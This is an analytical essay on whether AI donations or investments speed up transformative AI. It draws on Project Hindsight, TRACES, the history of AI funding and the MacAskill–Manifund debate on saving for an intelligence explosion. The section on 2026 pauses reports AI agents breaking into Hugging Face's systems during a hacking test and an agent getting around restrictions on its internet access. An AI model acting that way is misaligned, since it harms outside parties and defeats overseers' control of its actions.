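### Money that replaces other money

Berk and van Binsbergen think that investors have much more effect when they provide new capital, but only if they fund projects that an ordinary investor would reject. If a project looks profitable, other investors will step in. A project that is worth doing but likely to lose money needs a funder willing to accept the loss, which favours donors.

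The model can take account of this. Let *c* be the share of a sum that replaces money others would have spent, *d* the number of further dollars that each dollar draws in, and *q* the usefulness of the spending compared with an average dollar. The sum *A* then brings transformative AI forward by about

*A*(1 − *c* + *d*)*q*/(*gR*) years.

The table applies this to $10 million, with *R* at $3 trillion and spending doubling every year. The values of *c*, *d* and *q* are invented.

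| What the $10 million pays for | *c* | *d* | *q* | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in a company with many willing investors | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 8 seconds |
| Research of average value that nobody else would fund | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 minutes |
| Similar research that draws in $20 for every dollar | 0 | 20 | 1 | 53 minutes |
| Research that nobody else would fund because it doesn't work | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

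On these numbers, a donor who funds neglected research of average value speeds up transformative AI 20 times as much per dollar as someone who invests in a popular company. But an investor who puts in $10 billion still speeds it up more in total, by about two hours.

The donor loses the advantage if companies were about to fund the research themselves, because *c* is then as high for the donor as for the investor. The NIH study found that public grants led to more private patents overall, which suggests that such cases are not the norm in medicine, but there is no similar study of AI. The problem in the last row may be more common. Other funders often turn a project down for good reasons, and it is hard to tell those projects from the ones they have overlooked.

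Some investors would belong in the third row of the table. When Peter Thiel backed DeepMind, hardly anyone else would invest in an AGI company, and far more money followed. He expected a profit, but his investment had the features that make a donation effective. A donor who gives to a laboratory that could easily have raised the same money from investors may achieve no more than someone who buys popular shares.

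## How the answer depends on when the money is spent

In the 1960s, the US Defense Department and the National Science Foundation each studied where new technology comes from and reached nearly opposite conclusions. The Defense Department found that research with no practical aim had contributed almost nothing to its newest weapons. The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of this research, found that this research made up most of the work behind five civilian inventions. They disagreed partly because they looked back over different lengths of time. Anyone comparing donors with investors in AI also has to choose how far back to look.

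### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), the Defense Department studied how much its newest equipment owed to recent research. Teams of scientists and engineers took 20 systems, including the Polaris missile and a night-vision scope, and looked for what each had that its predecessor lacked. They then used documents and interviews to trace these advances back to the people who had the ideas. They described 710 "events", each a new idea and the first work to test it. They counted only work done after the Second World War, and each team had about three months.

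*Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in *Science* by Sherwin and Isenson, reported that only 10% of the innovations existed when engineers designed the older systems. It classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Undirected science, meaning research done only to extend knowledge, accounted for 0.3%, or about two of the 710 events.

The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) was partly a response. It covers the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation, a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas to study them. The study's researchers traced the work behind these inventions back 50 years or more, in one case to the 1850s. About 70% of the key events were "non-mission" research, done to understand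 something without regard to its use.

If TRACES had counted only events from the 20 years before the average invention, the share of non-mission research would have fallen from 70% to somewhere between 41% and 53%. By the start of that period, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the events in research aimed at an application. Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, and only 21 of those would remain. Between 19 and 30 of the other 30 would remain, depending on how many were late development work.

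Even after that large drop, the figure is still far above 0.3%, so the window explains only part of the difference. The choice of cases probably explains more. A new missile resembles the old one, and the Hindsight teams left out everything the two had in common. TRACES studied inventions with no close predecessors, so it counted all the science behind them.

The two studies also classified research differently. Hindsight did not count research as undirected if it was clearly part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission. If a physicist on a navy programme studied crystals out of curiosity, the work might have counted as directed in Hindsight but as non-mission in TRACES. The Hindsight teams also gave every event the same weight, so a minor improvement to a torpedo counted as much as the transistor.

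Each agency got the result that suited its budget, but the Defense Department's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned readers not to use its findings to judge the value of science as a whole. It doubted that anyone ignorant of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. It also noticed that engineers constantly used Ohm's law and Newton's laws, which they had learned as students. Old science had therefore contributed to the weapons through engineers' education, which fits Arora and colleagues' findings about trained scientists.

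### Choosing a window for AI

A study of AI modeled on Hindsight might compare a leading model of 2026 with GPT-3 and count only the differences. Companies probably produced most of those differences by buying chips, collecting data and doing years of engineering. The transformer would not count, because GPT-3 already used it. A study modeled on TRACES would start with the perceptron or earlier, and would find mostly government money, with occasional donations. Supporters of either donations or investment can therefore choose a time period that favors their side.

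The time window that matters to a funder today depends on when transformative AI will arrive. The Hindsight teams found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapons system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. If AI research took similarly long to be used, a donor who funded undirected research today would mostly be too late to contribute to transformative AI in 2036, but might have paid for something essential if it arrived in 2060.

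The delay between an AI research idea and its use in a major system has varied widely. AlexNet came 26 years after backpropagation, but neural attention became the main part of Google's transformer within three years. Delays are likely to be shorter now that companies have the chips to try a promising idea at once. Even so, the sooner someone expects transformative AI, the weaker the case for giving to pure research in order to bring it about.

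### What $10 million bought in three periods

A donation's effect also depends on what else the field is short of at the time. The table's figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the oldest grants look somewhat smaller than they would in today's money.

| Period | What was scarce | What $10 million would have bought |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 2012 | Funders willing to support neural networks for years | 28 grants the size of Geoffrey Hinton's from the System Development Foundation |
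| About 2012 to 2019 | Leading researchers, and funders who would back general AI without a product | Ten weeks of OpenAI's spending in 2018 |
| Since about 2020 | Chips, data centres and, at times, adequate safeguards | About two hours of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026 |

**Before investors were interested.** Twice in the early decades, funders lost faith in AI and funding collapsed, in periods known as *AI winters*. Governments largely caused the first, in the 1970s. In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military purpose, and in Britain a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the government to cut most of its support for university AI research. The second winter followed the boom in expert systems, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that investment had collapsed by the early 1990s.

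When a researcher's usual funder gives up during an AI winter, the researcher needs another funder with a different opinion. The Hindsight teams found several cases in weapons research where a scientist disagreed with his peers about the best approach, left, found funding elsewhere and turned out to be right. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field needs many sources of money. Hinton's early career followed much the same course, and keeping someone like him in research cost very little.

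But a donor in 1985 had no reliable way to know that Hinton was the researcher to fund. Investors at the time mostly put their money into expert systems. AlexNet also wasn't possible until gaming chips were available, and no gift for research on methods could have replaced them.

After AlexNet's success in 2012, companies began hiring researchers in large numbers, but experiments were still cheap enough for small laboratories to lead. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some celebrated papers came from models people had trained on a laptop at a conference. Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, remembers the field as "kind of sleepy", which left room for donors.

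In these years, either a donor or an investor could start a leading laboratory with enough money and a good list of researchers to recruit. OpenAI's donors did this, as DeepMind's investors had slightly earlier. But larger gifts went to universities. In 2018 the financier Stephen Schwarzman gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $350 million for a college of computing, about two and a half times what all of OpenAI's donors gave in its first four years. Paul Allen gave $40 million for a computing school at the University of Washington, in addition to $125 million for Ai2.

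Schwarzman's donation may have achieved as much per dollar as the donations to OpenAI, only more slowly. A student who started a doctorate at the new college in 2019 would have finished in about 2024, when companies badly needed researchers, but nobody seems to have traced where those students went.

Chips are now in short supply, so an extra dollar of investment often only moves a company ahead of others waiting for them. Donors can't buy a leading laboratory. Mike Kubzansky of the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay's founder, told the Chronicle, "You can't play on the capital expenditure turf."

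### What a donation can still change

EleutherAI began when volunteers, angry that OpenAI had not published the code for GPT-3, set out to build an open alternative. It became a nonprofit in early 2023. Biderman says the laboratory no longer tries to build the largest open models because others with far bigger budgets now do. It studies how AI systems reach decisions and maintains widely used datasets and training software.

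Ai2 has retreated in a similar way. Ted Schmitt, one of its directors, told the Chronicle that there are "some things that we don't need to do anymore" because companies will do them. This is an example of crowding out. A donor who paid Ai2 to compete with a commercial chatbot would be buying something companies already provide.

Open models are a better use of donations if they offer what commercial ones leave out. Meta and several Chinese companies have let anyone download their models, but they have usually not released the training data. Ai2 has published data and code along with its models, so outside researchers can change one part of the data or code and see what happens. This helps people study how models learn, and some of what they discover will help companies build better models. The cost need not be enormous. The Chinese company DeepSeek claimed to have trained an impressive model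 for about $6 million, though that figure excludes its earlier experiments and is still twice EleutherAI's yearly budget.

Donors can also fund research on approaches that companies neglect. Jerry Kaplan, the former Stanford researcher, told the Chronicle that investors rush in after each advance and that this "distorts the field, usually for a few years". If he is right, the present boom is a good time to look for methods unlike the current ones. But a new method may show its advantages only in a large experiment, so a donor who funded the idea would probably still need a company to test it.

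AI systems now do part of AI research themselves, so a donated dollar buys more research, but the resulting discoveries speed up progress by less. If AI can do half of a small laboratory's work at a tenth of the usual cost, the same work costs 55% as much as before, and a donated dollar buys about 1.8 times as much research. Companies get the same saving, however, and they can use their best models before anyone else. If AI also makes companies three times as fast at finding ideas, they need only one year to reach an idea that would have taken them three. A donor who funds that discovery today then brings progress forward by one year instead of three.

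### The pauses of 2026

Safety and security concerns, rather than a lack of money, sometimes held back the leading laboratories in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped more work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

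OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, so another investor could not have ended these pauses by offering more money. OpenAI said it would resume the work it stopped in September only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A donor who had funded the right safety research a few years earlier might have shortened the delay, bringing transformative AI slightly closer while trying to make it safer. But companies have a strong reason to fund that research themselves, because idle chips are expensive.

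The pauses were also short and partial. If every laboratory had stopped completely for two weeks, the delay would have nearly cancelled the 16-day speedup that a lasting 5% rise in everyone's spending produces in the spending model. But only some training stopped, and competitors carried on. A year-long pause, however, would outweigh anything an ordinary donor or investor could do.

### Giving now or investing first

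A donor can also keep the money and give it away later. The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that large donors should save most of their money to spend during an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress accelerates sharply. They make this argument in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal conversation about early-stage research.

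They think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply a fortune by 10 to 100 through investment, because the market has not yet priced it in. They also expect money to buy more later. Charities struggle to grow today because good staff are hard to find, but AI that can fully replace human workers would remove that limit. A donor could then pay for huge numbers of AI researchers to work on neglected problems such as defence against engineered diseases.

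The upper end of the predicted returns is hard to believe for the largest companies. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading, so a 100-fold return would make it worth more than the whole world now produces in a year. The economy would have to grow enormously first, and shareholders would have to keep a good part of the gains. One reader of a reply to MacAskill said that anyone who could reliably earn such returns should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street.

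In that reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Manifund reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors might give about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%. For a donor with $1 billion, that is $300–500 million instead of $50 million. Manifund has an interest in the answer because it runs a grant-making programme, to which it suggests giving $100 million.

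Manifund's main argument for giving now is that other donors' wealth will grow just as fast, since many future donors already own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half of the field's donations. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, other donors will be giving $1 trillion a year, and the $10 billion will be about 1% of the total.

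The fall from half to 1% comes from the new donors, whom Manifund assumes would give $100 billion a year even without any growth. Investment returns don't contribute to it, because they multiply everyone's money by ten and cancel out. Giving $100 billion a year at a rate of 5%, the usual minimum for American private foundations, would take $2 trillion of charitable wealth, roughly the value of all of Anthropic. Donors could give faster than that, but the example probably exaggerates how much new donors will give.

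MacAskill's and Manifund's conclusions also depend on different assumptions about how quickly good opportunities run out. If a dollar does the same amount of good whenever it is given, waiting for a tenfold return is ten times better. If the good done rises with the logarithm of total giving, as Manifund's focus on shares roughly implies, then adding $1 billion to $1 billion now is worth ln 2, or 0.69, while adding $10 billion to $1 trillion later is worth ln 1.01, or 0.01. In that case, giving now is about 70 times better. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

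MacAskill and Manifund disagree less about what to do this year. MacAskill thinks some of the best gifts now are those that prepare organisations to use far more money later, and Manifund replies that most ordinary gifts do this anyway. New organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust. MacAskill worries that charities may have to learn such lessons one after another in the real world, however much AI labour they can buy. Forethought also says the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because a small gift is less likely to use up the good opportunities.

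Manifund has another objection to handing most of the money to AI systems during an intelligence explosion. It argues that people may have lost much of their influence by then, and that asking AI to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on making AI safe comes close to letting it take over.

Both sides mainly want to make AI go well. Someone who instead wants to bring it about sooner can't follow MacAskill's advice, because once an intelligence explosion has begun there is little left to bring forward. The spending model leaves out the years that research takes to become useful, so it may seem to favour investing for as long as possible and giving just before the end. A donor to capability research who waits too long will have paid for results that nobody needs any more.

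### Savings as investment in AI

Donors who save in the way MacAskill suggests would put much of their money into AI companies. That money is commercial investment until they give it away, by the test of whether the funder gets shares in return. On MacAskill's figure, a donor with $1 billion might hold $950 million in AI shares for most of the next three years. Even if the donor intends the money for AI safety, the companies can use any part that buys new shares to build more capable AI.

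If a single donor spent all $950 million on new shares, and 95% of it replaced money that other investors would have supplied, transformative AI would arrive about 12 minutes sooner in the spending model. Buying existing shares would have even less effect, and founders and employees who keep their shares add no new capital.

Some charitable money is in AI shares for other reasons. In 2024 the Omidyar Network took a stake in Anthropic, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy says was meant to help keep the company to its ethical commitments. The OpenAI Foundation has a far larger stake in OpenAI, and nearly all of its wealth depends on that company's success. Its grants in 2025 came to about 0.02% of the value of that stake.
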